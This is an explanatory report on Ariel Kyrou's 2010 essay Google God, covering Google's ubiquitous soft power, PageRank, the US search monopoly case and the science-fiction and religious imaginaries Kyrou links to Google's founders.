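# Ariel Kyrou's Google God (2010): a French essay on Google as a quasi-divine power

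## Ariel Kyrou, his book and the Google of 2010

Ariel Kyrou's *Google God* (2010) is a French essay on the American search company Google and the power it had gained over everyday life. The subtitle, *Big Brother n'existe pas, il est partout*, means "Big Brother does not exist, he is everywhere". The Paris publisher Inculte released it in its series Temps réel ("real time"). It is a small volume of 277 pages, with a bibliography.

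The comparison of Google to God in Kyrou's title came partly from Google itself. In 2002 the magazine *Red Herring* asked Sergey Brin, who had founded the company with Larry Page, what a perfect search engine would look like. "It would be the mind of God," Brin answered, in a passage that Simon Willison (2002) copied onto his weblog in *The mind of God*. By 2010 French readers had many books on Google. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2010), in a review also titled *Google God*, called them a literary genre that ran from boot-licking to raving paranoia. Bruno Racine (2010), in *Google et le nouveau monde*, discussed digital libraries and the scanning of books. Kyrou chose a stranger subject, the dreams of the people who built Google.

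### The author

Kyrou is a journalist, essayist and radio host who writes on new technology, electronic music, science fiction and twentieth-century artistic avant-gardes. He is also an associate researcher at Costech, a laboratory of the technical university at Compiègne. Costech's journal published his essay *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). When Nathalie Dufayet interviewed him in January 2025 for *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou* (2025), he was one of the chief editors of the journal *Multitudes* and taught a course on imagined futures at the university of Versailles Saint-Quentin.

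Science fiction runs through most of his work. Three years before *Google God*, he published *Paranofictions*, a guide to living in what he called a science-fiction age. He later published *Dans les imaginaires du futur* (2020), *ABC Dick* (2021), on the American novelist Philip K. Dick, and *Philofictions* (2024). He also co-wrote a television documentary on Dick for Arte in 2016. He studied Google as a critic studies a novel, by looking for its influences. This is an unusual way to study a company. It can find things an accountant would miss, but it can also credit works with an influence they never had.

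### The thesis and the subtitle

Kyrou describes Google as ruling without giving orders. People keep returning to it because it is useful, unobtrusive and available everywhere. He explains its ambition to be everywhere by looking beyond its business plan to science fiction and an old dream of knowing everything. Bortzmeyer reports Kyrou's claim that understanding Google requires understanding the books its founders and engineers read. Kyrou criticizes Google but also credits its technical skill, and he borrows the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang's comparison of the company to a beekeeper, who lives off the bees but has every reason to look after them.

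The Big Brother of the subtitle comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where he is the face of a ruling party that watches citizens through screens in their homes. Everyone knows about the screens, and fear makes people obey. In 2010 people already associated the name with Google. A Dutch documentary that Nikola Danaylov (2010) recommended on his weblog that September raised the question of how to convince people that Google "isn't a Big Brother company".

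Kyrou replies that nobody like Big Brother exists, but that this is no comfort. No party is behind the search box, and nobody is forced to use it. Yet searches, messages and requests for maps leave records wherever people use these services. The French artist albertine meunier used her own data to show how much these records add up to. Google's Search History service, launched in 2006, stored users' queries without anyone having to spy on them. She printed hers from November 2006 to January 2011 as a book, without commentary.

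The literary scholar Bertrand Gervais discusses her book in *Google et la société de la requête*, and he also quotes the line from Kyrou that best explains the second half of the subtitle. On page 20 of *Google God*, Kyrou writes that Google's horizon is the internet as "everyware", a pun that combines "everywhere" with "software" and "hardware". It means computing that is all around us and no longer needs computers, or at least machines that look like computers. Unlike a telescreen on the wall, everyware gives people no object to point at and hate.

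Two years later, Yvan Hochet, a French librarian in training, had much the same idea. In *Google : tu es si près de moi*, he took a comedian's line about looking for God and applied it to Google, which he said is like sugar in coffee, everywhere and invisible, and the harder one looks, the less one finds. The article is one-sided, because the library journal that published it had asked contributors to collect arguments for or against the company, and Hochet wrote against. Still, it suggests that Kyrou's mix of God and surveillance came easily to French readers of the time.

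The claim that Big Brother does not exist is the weaker part of the subtitle. In 2010 a single company, Google, held the records on its servers, where a dishonest employee or someone with a court order might gain access to them. The paradox works only if "Big Brother" means a will to dominate, and Google's record-keeping alone cannot show whether it had one.

### The state of the sources

*Google God* has no open online edition, so this report reconstructs its argument from other sources, some of which provide stronger evidence than others. Page references exist for only a few passages. Gervais cites page 20 for "everyware", and Kyrou cites pages 205 to 216 in a 2018 endnote about the hopes of Google's founders for a search engine as clever as a person.

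For other parts of the book, this report relies on reviews from 2010. Bortzmeyer's review is the source for the claim about the founders' reading, Kyrou's explanation of Google's success in advertising, and the beekeeper. A passage on whether technology can be neutral comes from Frédérique Roussel's review in the newspaper *Libération*. Anne-Claire Ousset quoted it from that review in the master's thesis *Is Google making us stupid?* (2010).

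The rest appears only in essays Kyrou wrote before and after the book. *La mutation androïde de Google* (Kyrou, 2009), an article for *Multitudes*, sets out the link between Google and the prophets of machine intelligence. It came out only a year before the book and is a fair guide to what he thought while writing the book. His 2018 essay returns to Google at length and calls for counter-fictions, his term for stories that open up futures other than those technology companies promise. This essay needs more care as a guide to the book, because Kyrou wrote it knowing that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind and that DeepMind's program had beaten a champion at the board game Go.

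### Four terms

Kyrou says Google is driven by an *imaginaire* (in English, an "imaginary"), the stock of images, stories and myths through which a group pictures a technology and its future. In 2018 he took a definition from Wikipedia and added that such fictions influence people's hopes and fears about machines as well as entertaining them. He does not use the term pejoratively. Engineers have an imaginary as much as cinema-goers do, and Kyrou thinks it can be an excellent source of invention. He also distinguishes it from ideology. In his view, a fondness for the film *Blade Runner* comes well before any doctrine about where machines should take humanity, though it may eventually contribute to one.

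Strong AI is the project of building a machine with a mind equal to a human one. A program that only does one task well, such as a spam filter, does not qualify. The philosopher John Searle brought the phrase into use in 1980, but the ambition is older. Kyrou applies the term to the artificial intelligence of the late 1950s and sees Google as its heir.

The singularity is a supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 lecture at NASA. Kyrou, talking to Dufayet, reduces Vinge's forecast to two outcomes. Either humans refuse to merge with the machines and die out, or they merge with them and nobody can say what follows. Kyrou admires Vinge's novels but thinks the lecture is worthless as science.

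By 2010 the word was also the name of a movement. That August, the Canadian magazine *Maisonneuve* (2010) described the movement as loose and named as its best-known figure the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who then had links to both NASA and Google, though Google did not hire him until 2012. On 1 April 2009, Google announced a fictitious artificial mind called CADIE as an April Fool's joke. Paul D. Fernhout (2009) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list the same day, in *The Singularity is here*. It described CADIE as "just another Google employee", with her own share of working time for personal projects. The joke is very weak evidence of what anyone at Google believed, but it does show that people there knew the story well enough to parody it.

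Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to carry humans beyond their biological limits, including death. It is often associated with the singularity, but the singularity is a prediction rather than a goal, and a person can expect it while dreading it. The World Transhumanist Association dates from the late 1990s, and the French association Technoprog from 2010, the year Kyrou's book was published.

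### Google in 2010

Most people first knew Google as a white page with a search box. Its original ranking method, PageRank, scored a web page by the number and rank of the pages that linked to it. In January 2011, the measurement firm comScore put Google's share of searches in the United States at 65.6%, against 16.1% for Yahoo and 13.1% for Microsoft's sites. Over three months around the same time, 46% of the world's internet users visited Google. Hochet describes schoolchildren who could not tell Google, the web and the internet apart, and who typed "google" into Google to find it.

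Google's revenue for 2010 was $29.3 billion, about 96% of it from advertising. Businesses used its AdWords system to bid on search terms, so that their links appeared when somebody searched for those terms. A second system, AdSense, put advertisements on other people's sites. Google's home page carried no advertisements, which helped it look like a public service. Hochet complained that the first page of results for *voiture* ("car") consisted entirely of car brands and sellers.

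Google had also built or bought many services besides search. It acquired the video site YouTube in 2006 and the advertising network DoubleClick in 2008. Its email service, Gmail, which dated from 2004, illustrates Kyrou's subtitle. Users got a large free mailbox, and in exchange Google's software scanned their messages to choose the advertisements shown beside them, without a human needing to read them.

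Google Books upset the French more than any other Google product. Google had been scanning the collections of large libraries since 2004 and had passed 15 million volumes by October 2010. Hochet conceded that the work was costly and earned almost nothing directly. The French objected on both cultural and legal grounds. Jean-Noël Jeanneney, a former head of the national library, had warned in a 2005 book that a private company can fail and its services disappear with it. In December 2009, a Paris court ruled against Google for copying books from the publishing group La Martinière without permission.

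Street View, which began in 2007, sent cars with cameras down public roads and put the pictures on Google's maps. In May 2010, a few months before *Google God* came out, the company admitted that the cars had also collected fragments of private data from open wireless networks in many countries. Google said it had never meant to collect the data, so the episode fits Kyrou's version of the company at least as well as it fits the image of Google as Big Brother.

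Google bought a startup called Android on 17 August 2005, a date Kyrou gives in his 2018 essay, and from late 2007 it offered Android's operating system to handset makers as open-source software. According to the research company Gartner, Android ran on about a quarter of the smartphones sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2010, up from 3.5% a year earlier. Of all Google's products, Android came closest to "everyware", because people carried their phones with them and didn't have to sit down at a desk to use them.

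Google's mission was to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful", and its motto was "Don't be evil". In *Google Me*, first published in French in 2007, the philosopher Barbara Cassin (2017) treats the two as founding slogans and finds them philosophically poor. She calls Google "a champion of cultural democracy, but without culture and without democracy". Hochet judged the company by its own published principles, one of which was that the need for information knows no borders. Yet in 2006 Google had agreed to filter what its users in China could find, though it later backed out.

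Kyrou criticized the assumption behind both phrases, that a tool which merely sorts information must be harmless. In the passage that opens Ousset's thesis, he asks how anyone can believe that a technology is neutral and that this supposed neutrality amounts to goodness. The question is a good one to ask about PageRank, since any ranking puts somebody last. But it slightly misdescribes Google, because "Don't be evil" is a promise about conduct that the company would not need to make if its tool could do no harm.

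On 7 February 2010, Google ran a television advertisement called "Parisian Love" during the Super Bowl. It showed little besides the search page, as an unseen user looked up a course of study in Paris, then how to impress a French girl, then churches, and finally how to assemble a cot. *Search On*, John A. Sweeney's study of the advertisement, has a line from the First Letter of John as its epigraph: "We love because he first loved us."

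## How Google holds power without giving orders

The power Kyrou describes can be called soft power, meaning influence that works through usefulness, habit and trust, without orders or threats. In his account, it also depends on users doing much of Google's work without pay and trusting Google more than he thinks they should.

### Everyware

A service becomes a habit only if people can reach it whenever they want. Kyrou's "everyware", computing that is all around them, makes this possible. Gervais's *Google et la société de la requête* quotes René König and Miriam Rasch, the editors of a collection of essays on web search, who compare search to tap water and electricity, which people use all day without knowing where they come from.

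Kyrou called everyware Google's horizon, so he was describing where the company was heading more than what it was in 2010. Google was still moving that way in 2015, when it updated phone search to show answers before users finished typing their questions. Gervais objects that the results arrive before people quite know what they want. Google doesn't tell them what to look for, but it makes a suggestion before they have decided.

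### Quiet advertising

According to Bortzmeyer's review, Kyrou argues that Google succeeded in advertising because its founders disliked and distrusted it. Its competitors covered their pages with enormous banners until readers were sick of them. Google chose discreet advertisements, which readers accepted much more easily, and took a large share of the market.

Google's founders already distrusted advertising when they were doctoral students at Stanford. In 1998, Brin and Page's paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* described their prototype and included an appendix on advertising and mixed motives. One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They pointed out that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its customers. They had also noticed that a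 major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when somebody typed the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that query. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

This confirms only half of Kyrou's argument. Brin and Page worried about corrupted results, not ugly pages. Their appendix doesn't mention small text advertisements, and their preferred solution was a transparent search engine run in the academic world. Their distrust may plausibly have led to Google's discreet advertisements, but the paper does not document this. A simpler explanation for the success of the text advertisements is that they matched the words people had just typed, which made them more useful than banners.

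Brin and Page also predicted that the market would probably tolerate "less blatant" bias, such as a small boost for friendly companies. This prediction is awkward for Kyrou, because Google's advertisements may seem discreet because the company is being polite or because they are hard to notice. In the American monopoly case against Google, the trial court found that the company's text advertisements "resemble" the unpaid links around them. Some of the acceptance that Kyrou credits to good manners may come from people not realizing they are looking at advertising.

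### The beekeeper and the bees

According to Bortzmeyer, Kyrou thinks it is a badly framed question to ask whether Google serves its users or uses them and exploits their ignorance. He compares Google to Moulier-Boutang's beekeeper, who both exploits the bees and cares for them. Unlike battery chickens, the bees fly off every day and return to the hive voluntarily.

Moulier-Boutang had been using bees to explain the digital economy since early 2005. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Yann Moulier Boutang asks, "Are we all just Google's worker bees?"* reports that he told the Society of the Query conference in November 2009, "You are working for Google!" He said that 15 million people were clicking and feeding data to the company every second. That number is far too high as a count of searches. Gervais reports over four and a half billion queries a day for early 2017, or about 52,000 a second.

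People do most of this work unintentionally. Moulier-Boutang (2013), in *La pollinisation humaine à l'ère numérique*, counts conversation, cooperation, play and sympathy as human pollination because they have benefits that nobody planned. Search engines and social networks record traces of this activity, and their owners can then capture part of its value. He argues that capturing even a tenth of it would create enormous commercial possibilities.

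PageRank shows how this works with links. Brin and Page imagined a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and starts again the other 15%.

Take a web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. The remaining 15% is shared out equally, which gives each page 0.05 to start with:

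- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is about 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. (Brin and Page's printed formula does not divide the 15% among the pages, so it gives scores three times as large, in the same order.) A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as much because its link comes from C, the top-scoring page, which links to nothing else. If B's author links to A instead of C, A rises to about 0.486 and C falls to 0.257.

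People wrote web pages and linked them to one another for their own reasons. Google's algorithm turned those links into a ranking that searchers wanted and that advertisers would pay to appear beside.

The comparison is weakest on the keeper's care for the bees. Moulier-Boutang describes American beekeepers who rent out swarms to pollinate crops. Those bees have weaker immune protection, and he says the keepers do not care at all about their health as long as the bees pollinate. So a beekeeper's interest in healthy bees depends on his business model.

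Kyrou later made smaller claims for the pollination image. In *La métaphore économique de la pollinisation*, Kyrou (2013) says that he and Moulier-Boutang meant it only to make people think, and that a metaphor is a stepping stone or a fable, not an equivalence. He also admits that bees have a good reputation, and that people would find a comparison with ants close to a nightmare. He repeats that the keeper does not chase the bees back to the hive, with Wikipedia as his example. Wikipedia suits the point better than Google does, because its contributors can edit, criticize and check what they are building, while Google's users have no say in the ranking.

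### Trust and neutrality

People who cannot inspect a ranking have to trust it. Kyrou challenges this trust by doubting that a technology can be neutral, or that being neutral would make it good. In an epigraph, Ousset quotes Melvin Kranzberg's similar view that a technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral.

PageRank is a good test of Kyrou's argument, because Brin and Page called it "an objective measure" of a page's citation importance. They also described a variant in which the bored surfer always restarts from one chosen page or group of pages. This allowed personalized rankings, and they thought it could make the system nearly impossible to cheat. In the three-page example, if the surfer always restarts at A, the scores become about 0.452 for A, 0.192 for B and 0.356 for C. A overtakes C although no link has changed. Kyrou is right on this point, because somebody has to decide where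 the surfer restarts, and no fact about the web settles that choice.

He is also right about goodness. Even an impartial ranking would only measure what website owners choose to link to, and they could all link to something false.

Brin and Page also wrote that even experts find it very hard to evaluate a search engine, which makes bias in one "particularly insidious". A company could slightly lower its competitors' scores, and probably nobody would notice. Their paper therefore supports Kyrou's argument about trust more strongly than his argument about advertising.

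### The contrast with Orwell

Orwell's Party rules in nearly the opposite way, through punishment and screens that ordinary members cannot switch off. When Winston Smith rebels in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Thought Police arrest him, and the Party tortures him until he loves Big Brother. Google needed people's goodwill from the beginning, because they could always type another address. Somebody who gives up Google today is not punished, though they may like their new search engine less. If power means command and punishment, Kyrou is right that Big Brother does not exist.

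### Pasquinelli's landlord

The Italian media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli also thought that critics spent too much time on Big Brother, but he judged Google more harshly than Kyrou did. In *Google's PageRank Algorithm* (2009), he traces the company's power to the algorithm and calls for a study of its economics instead of more criticism of surveillance and censorship. He calls Google the "rentier of the common intellect", a rentier being someone who lives on income from owning something that other people need.

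Matteo Pasquinelli presented the argument at the same conference as Moulier-Boutang. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Matteo Pasquinelli* (2009), he said that besides its usefulness and price, a commodity has a "network value", which comes from its circulation. Each link to a page adds some of this value to it. Google indexes what people have made and linked for free, and earns advertising money from the result.

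Comparing Google to a landlord leaves out the beekeeper's care, because a landlord collects rent whether or not he looks after his tenants. But "rent" understates what Google does, since somebody has to build and run a search engine before there is anything to collect. Still, Brin and Page reported that a medium-sized workstation could compute PageRank for 26 million pages in a few hours, which is very little work compared with writing and linking those pages.

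In the discussion after the talk, one objection was that only people who publish on the web, a limited group, make links. In the three-page example, someone who only searches does not change any score. Another objection was that Google did not rank pages by PageRank alone and also used human evaluators. Both objections are sound, and they count against treating PageRank as the whole of Google's value machine. They weaken the idea of unpaid work less, because people who only search also supply Google with data, as the monopoly case later showed.

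### The search monopoly case

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over the contracts that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out his findings. It argues the government's side but quotes the court's opinions throughout.

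The court found that records of what people search for and which results they choose are a "critical" input for a search engine. These records help it decide which sites to visit and which results to put first. Better results bring in more users, whose searches bring in more data and advertising money. Moulier-Boutang had told his audience something similar about clicking. Even people who have never made a link contribute data this way.

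The court's findings give less support to the claim that users return freely. Relatively few people type a search engine's address. Most use the search bar in a browser or a search box on their phone, which already has a default search engine. Users can change the default, but the court found that they "rarely do so" and that many do not know it exists. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to be the exclusive default, almost four times all its other search costs combined. The agreements closed off roughly half the search market to its rivals.

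Some of this was in place well before Kyrou wrote. Google began paying Apple for exclusivity in 2005, when it feared that Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 Apple asked for the option to make other search engines the default while still receiving its share of the revenue. Google refused then and again in 2012. Phone makers who wanted Google's app store on their Android devices had to put its search box on the home screen. Google gave users no orders, but it got part of its "everyware" by setting contract conditions for the companies that sold them their phones.

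The government puts Google's share of American searches at 80% in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, with nearly 95% on mobile devices. (The 2009 figure is well above comScore's for early 2011, so the starting point depends on the measure.)

In September 2025 Mehta ruled on remedies, banning exclusive contracts and ordering Google to share some data with competitors and supply them with search results. These measures last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban might harm the companies that receive the money. Both sides appealed. The states argue that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ.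 To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeal was still pending in late 2026, and the two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

A defender of the beekeeper comparison can reasonably answer that bees do not compare hives before choosing one. They return to the hive wherever the keeper has put it. "Volunteer" only meant that nobody drags them home, which is still true of people who could change a setting and don't. The defender can also cite Google's lawyers, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, who say that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it offered the best experience for their users and the most advertising revenue. The government argues that even the best product gives a company no right to hinder its rivals,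 so it does not need to deny that Google is good.

The idea that Google looks after its users as a beekeeper looks after his bees is harder to defend. A beekeeper takes care of his bees because he would otherwise lose them, but Google pays browser and phone makers to make it the default search engine, so it can neglect its users for much longer before they leave. We don't know how many people would return to Google without these payments. If the courts do ban them, browser and phone makers will have to choose a default without Google's money, which will allow a much better test of Kyrou's claim that people use Google voluntarily.

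## Science fiction and religion in Kyrou's account of Google

Kyrou looks at what Google's founders and engineers read and watched to explain why two computer scientists who had found a good way to rank web pages began talking about artificial brains. Bortzmeyer liked this approach. He complained that Cassin quoted Kant and Plato in her book on Google, whereas Kyrou quoted Philip K. Dick and many other science fiction writers. He thought this helped Kyrou explain a company that mixed an anti-authoritarian culture with capitalist success.

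Kyrou claims that these books changed what Google built, and in his 2009 article he describes the imaginary as Google's fuel. A reader could doubt this and still accept that the books help outsiders understand Google's jokes and product names.

### Life as information

Kyrou's 2009 article contrasts Google's modest-looking tools with what he calls a demented imaginary, which he traces to the strong AI of the late 1950s. His symbol for it is Singularity University, a summer school that Google funded from June 2009 and that taught Kurzweil's idea of the singularity.

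Kyrou says this circle holds as dogma that life depends on how matter is organized, not on the matter itself, and so life is information. The usual argument is that a living body keeps replacing its atoms yet remains the same body, so what lasts must be a pattern, which someone could in principle write down and copy into another material. If so, a mind could run on a computer as well as in a brain. People who believe this might see organizing the world's information as a step towards making a mind.

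That last step is the weakest. Even someone who accepts that a mind is a pattern needs a reason to think that a search index could become a mind, since a library catalogue is also very well organized and nobody thinks it is alive. Moreover, the dogma is Kurzweil's, and a company can pay for a summer school without sharing all its teachers' beliefs. Kyrou therefore needs evidence of what Google's own people wanted.

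### What the founders said

In his 2018 essay, Kyrou quotes Page, in a talk from the early 2000s, saying that the ultimate search engine would be at least as smart as people. He also quotes Brin, who told *Newsweek* in March 2004 that people would be better off with all the world's information wired to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. Kyrou's endnote cites pages 205 to 216 of *Google God*, so this part of his argument about fiction has the firmest link to the book.

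The American writer Nicholas Carr had already put the two quotations side by side in his article *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), whose title Ousset reused for her thesis. He also quoted a remark by Page that supports Kyrou's argument even more: "For us, working on search is a way to work on artificial intelligence."

Page already held this view in 2000, when he said in a joint interview with Brin, reproduced in the Academy of Achievement's *Sergey Brin*, that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google". Google went public four years later, so he didn't invent the ambition afterwards for investors. He reasoned, without drawing on fiction, that a perfect search engine would have to understand everything on the web and what each person wanted, and that a machine that could do both would be an AI. He added that Google was nowhere near this but could gradually get closer.

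Brin compared the ultimate search engine to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The Japan Times (2016) quotes his hope that Google's version "would never have a bug like HAL did", and his view that Google had come part of the way. It dates the remark to 2004, while The Dawsonite's *This is how Google and its advertisers will really get inside your head* (2013) dates it to 2002 and calls it half-joking.

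Kyrou writes that Google's founders often talked about their search engine as if it were a baby HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, until they became more careful. He thinks the film makes it believable that a machine everyone considers perfect could fail completely. Brin treated HAL's killings as a defect that better engineers would avoid. This fits Kyrou's complaint that some of Silicon Valley's best-known figures pick up clichés from films and miss the films' deeper meaning.

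### Android, Nexus and Effinger's modules

Google acquired the name Android along with Andy Rubin's startup, but it chose the name Nexus One for the phone it began selling in January 2010. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), a bounty hunter tracks down escaped Nexus-6 androids. Ridley Scott based *Blade Runner* (1982) on the novel and kept the name Nexus-6. Dick's daughter, Isa Dick Hackett, told reporters that she saw "a very obvious connection" and that nobody had consulted the family, according to The Register (2009).

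Kyrou's best evidence that the connection between Google's Nexus phones and the androids of *Blade Runner* was deliberate comes from Andy Rubin, who launched the Nexus range. On 7 January 2016, after leaving Google, Rubin celebrated on Twitter the "birth" of Roy Batty, the Nexus 6 android played by Rutger Hauer. Batty's file in the film gives his activation date as 8 January 2016. Kyrou suggests that Rubin could now enjoy the joke without worrying about Philip K. Dick's heirs. He writes that it is *as if* Google's phones were the first steps towards the film's androids.

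Rubin's message is good evidence of his taste in films. The name alone is weaker evidence, because the word was common. Boing Boing's *Philip K. Dick's estate threatens Google* (2010) counted hundreds of live trademarks that used it, and the US trademark office rejected Google's application because a telecoms company already held the mark. Even if Google meant the name as a tribute, the phone could have had the same screen and software under another name.

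Kyrou also compares Google Glass, a computer built into glasses, and Brin's talk of brain implants to George Alec Effinger's novel *When Gravity Fails* (1987). Effinger's characters plug modules into their skulls to gain knowledge or a new personality. The comparison explains the idea's appeal very well. But Kyrou does not indicate that anyone at Google had read Effinger, and inventors and novelists can easily arrive at the same idea separately.

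HAL, the most famous of these machines, does not fit the subtitle of *Google God* well. Kyrou finds something of Big Brother's grandiosity in HAL, whose eye seems to see everything. He contrasts it with the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), which has no body, talks to huge numbers of people at once and becomes so familiar that the hero falls in love with it. This quiet, helpful machine is much closer to Kyrou's "everyware", although the film came out after the book and so cannot have inspired the Google of 2010.

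### Google as a god

In the 2018 essay, Kyrou describes a Google that aims to be the whole internet, passes on all the information in the universe and acts for the good. Believers traditionally describe God similarly, as present everywhere, all-knowing and good.

In 2002 Brin said that a perfect search engine would be "the mind of God". As Willison copied the remark, Brin added Page's view that such an engine would understand people's wishes perfectly and answer with "exactly what you need". A machine that gives people what they need, rather than what they want, must first judge what is good for them, which is closer to what believers call providence. By 2008 Google promised only "exactly what you want" in its own definition of such an engine, as Carr quotes it.

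People who call Google a god may mean that it resembles one, that its makers want to build one, or that its users treat it as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and Kyrou's title covers all three.

Writers have found several resemblances between Google and God, but these don't reveal anyone's intentions, since a company could become godlike in some respects without anyone planning it. Salon's *Google wants to be God's mind* (2015) argues that both collect data passively and notice everything, from a falling sparrow to a click, though Google can detect the sparrow's fall only if somebody puts it online. In Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel*, librarians dream of one book that indexes all the others, and whoever found it would be like a god. The media scholar Ken Hillis thinks Google has taken that role. The comparison with God was familiar before Kyrou used it. Carr called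 the last chapter of his book *The Big Switch* "iGod", as Citizendium's entry on his article notes.

Brin's remark is the most direct evidence that Google's makers wanted to build a god, though he was answering a question about a perfect search engine at an informal dinner. The other evidence comes from two men around the company who were not speaking for it. In her interview with Kyrou, Dufayet recalls that when *Scientific American* asked Kurzweil in 2011 whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". She also mentions Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car, who founded a religious movement called Way of the Future to promote a god based on AI.

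Kyrou tells Dufayet that transhumanism is a new belief that rests on traditional religious imagery, especially the figure of Christ (presumably his resurrection), and on blind faith in the intellectual power of future machines. He discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined people escaping death by moving their minds into robot bodies. In its strongest form, Kyrou says, this vision is of humans becoming gods.

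Brin's *Newsweek* remark fits that description better than it fits the idea of building a god. In the first of its two versions, the user ends up knowing everything. *Google et la société de la requête* quotes Stéphane Degoutin, who warns of the "sirens of omniscience" and says that people who cannot bear to leave any detail unknown will lose the ability to generalize. Degoutin is worried about people's desire to know everything themselves, which does not require a god.

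The claim about users has the least support. In August 2006 Matt MacPherson started a website called the Church of Google. *Is Google God ?* quotes its creed, according to which the search engine was the closest humanity had come to directly experiencing a god. The creed reads like a parody, and even if the site's followers were sincere, their beliefs would be little evidence of what other users think. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia discusses a more serious version of the claim from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote in 1954 that people cannot live without the sacred. Ellul argued that once technology has driven the gods out of the world, people transfer their reverence to it.

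This may be true of the crowds at a product launch, but it fits poorly with Kyrou's account of Google as something people use constantly and hardly notice, since people can depend on a service, as they do on tap water, without worshipping it.

### Whether fiction steered decisions

Google's origins count against the strong form of Kyrou's thesis, because curiosity about a very large set of links explains them without any influence from novels. "We didn't start out to do a search engine at all," Page said in the 2000 interview. In late 1995 he began collecting links because he and his adviser thought it was a good idea, and he hoped to get a dissertation out of it. He reversed the links to see who linked to a given page. About 10,000 pages linked to Stanford's home page, so he needed a way to decide which ten to show. The resulting method ranked universities in the order he expected, which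 gave him the idea of using it for search.

Page's ambition to build an AI had a source closer to home than Kubrick. His father was a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at Michigan State University, and the family home was full of early personal computers and science magazines, according to the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*.

Brin is a better example for Kyrou. In the 2000 interview he named books that had inspired him, and The Independent's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin says these 2 books changed his life* begins with the physicist Richard Feynman's memoirs. Brin liked Feynman's wish to be both an artist and a scientist, like Leonardo da Vinci. Business Insider identifies the other book as Neal Stephenson's science fiction novel *Snow Crash*, whose hero does much of his research by questioning a software librarian. Brin's own statement is stronger evidence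 than a resemblance noticed by a critic, but it does not connect the novel to any particular decision.

Carr explains the same quotations without science fiction. He thinks it is natural for gifted mathematicians with plenty of money and many computer scientists to want to build an AI, because it is the hardest problem they could work on. He also sees a different religion at Google, that of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch to find the one best way to do each job. Google ran thousands of experiments a day and used the results to adjust its algorithms. Carr adds that the more pages people view, the more advertisements Google can show them. Measurement and advertising explain everyday decisions about the search page more convincingly than HAL does.

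Kyrou notes that Amazon and Apple also invested heavily in AI, though their leaders' statements showed hardly any dream of creating a godlike machine. He wonders whether they were just more careful about what they said. The comparison is awkward for his essay, because if companies without the dream make similar investments, the dream may not be the reason for the investment. He also asks whether Silicon Valley's talk of science fiction is naive or a media strategy to make people accept AI in ordinary products. If it is a strategy, the quotations show how these companies wanted to look.

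Google's later hesitation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a science-fiction imaginary drives the company. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. *Sergey Brin* (2025) quotes Brin as saying in December 2025 that Google "didn't take it all that seriously", did not necessarily invest in the computing power to scale it up, and was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". People who had wanted a HAL for fifteen years had a promising way to build one but held back out of ordinary caution.

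Kyrou could answer that a dream may sustain research for decades without determining when a product is launched. This is plausible, since somebody at Google had to think the research worth paying for, but it is a smaller claim. The influence of fiction would be easier to see in a decision that the business plan explains badly. Google Books is one candidate, though Google's stated mission would also explain it.

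Kyrou acknowledges this doubt in *Philofictions* (2024), where he writes that nobody knows scientifically how much power imaginaries have, and that it may be great, tiny or different from one person to another. He prefers to bet on their ability to change things in the long run. That bet is a reasonable way to choose what to write, but it isn't evidence of what caused Google's actions.

### Ganascia's objections

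Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French AI researcher, criticized the whole way of thinking behind these dreams in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). Kyrou quotes him at length in the 2018 essay and partly agrees with him.

One objection concerns machine autonomy. Kyrou sees something of HAL in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and he describes the excitement when another Google team built an AI that designed a second AI, which one article called its "child". Ganascia distinguishes technical autonomy, in which a machine senses, decides and acts without human intervention, from philosophical autonomy, in which a being sets its own rules and goals. Programs like AlphaGo learn by reinforcement, trying things and adjusting according to a reward. People choose what to reward, and Ganascia says the machine cannot change that choice. AlphaGo could find moves that nobody had taught it, but it could not replace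 winning with another goal.

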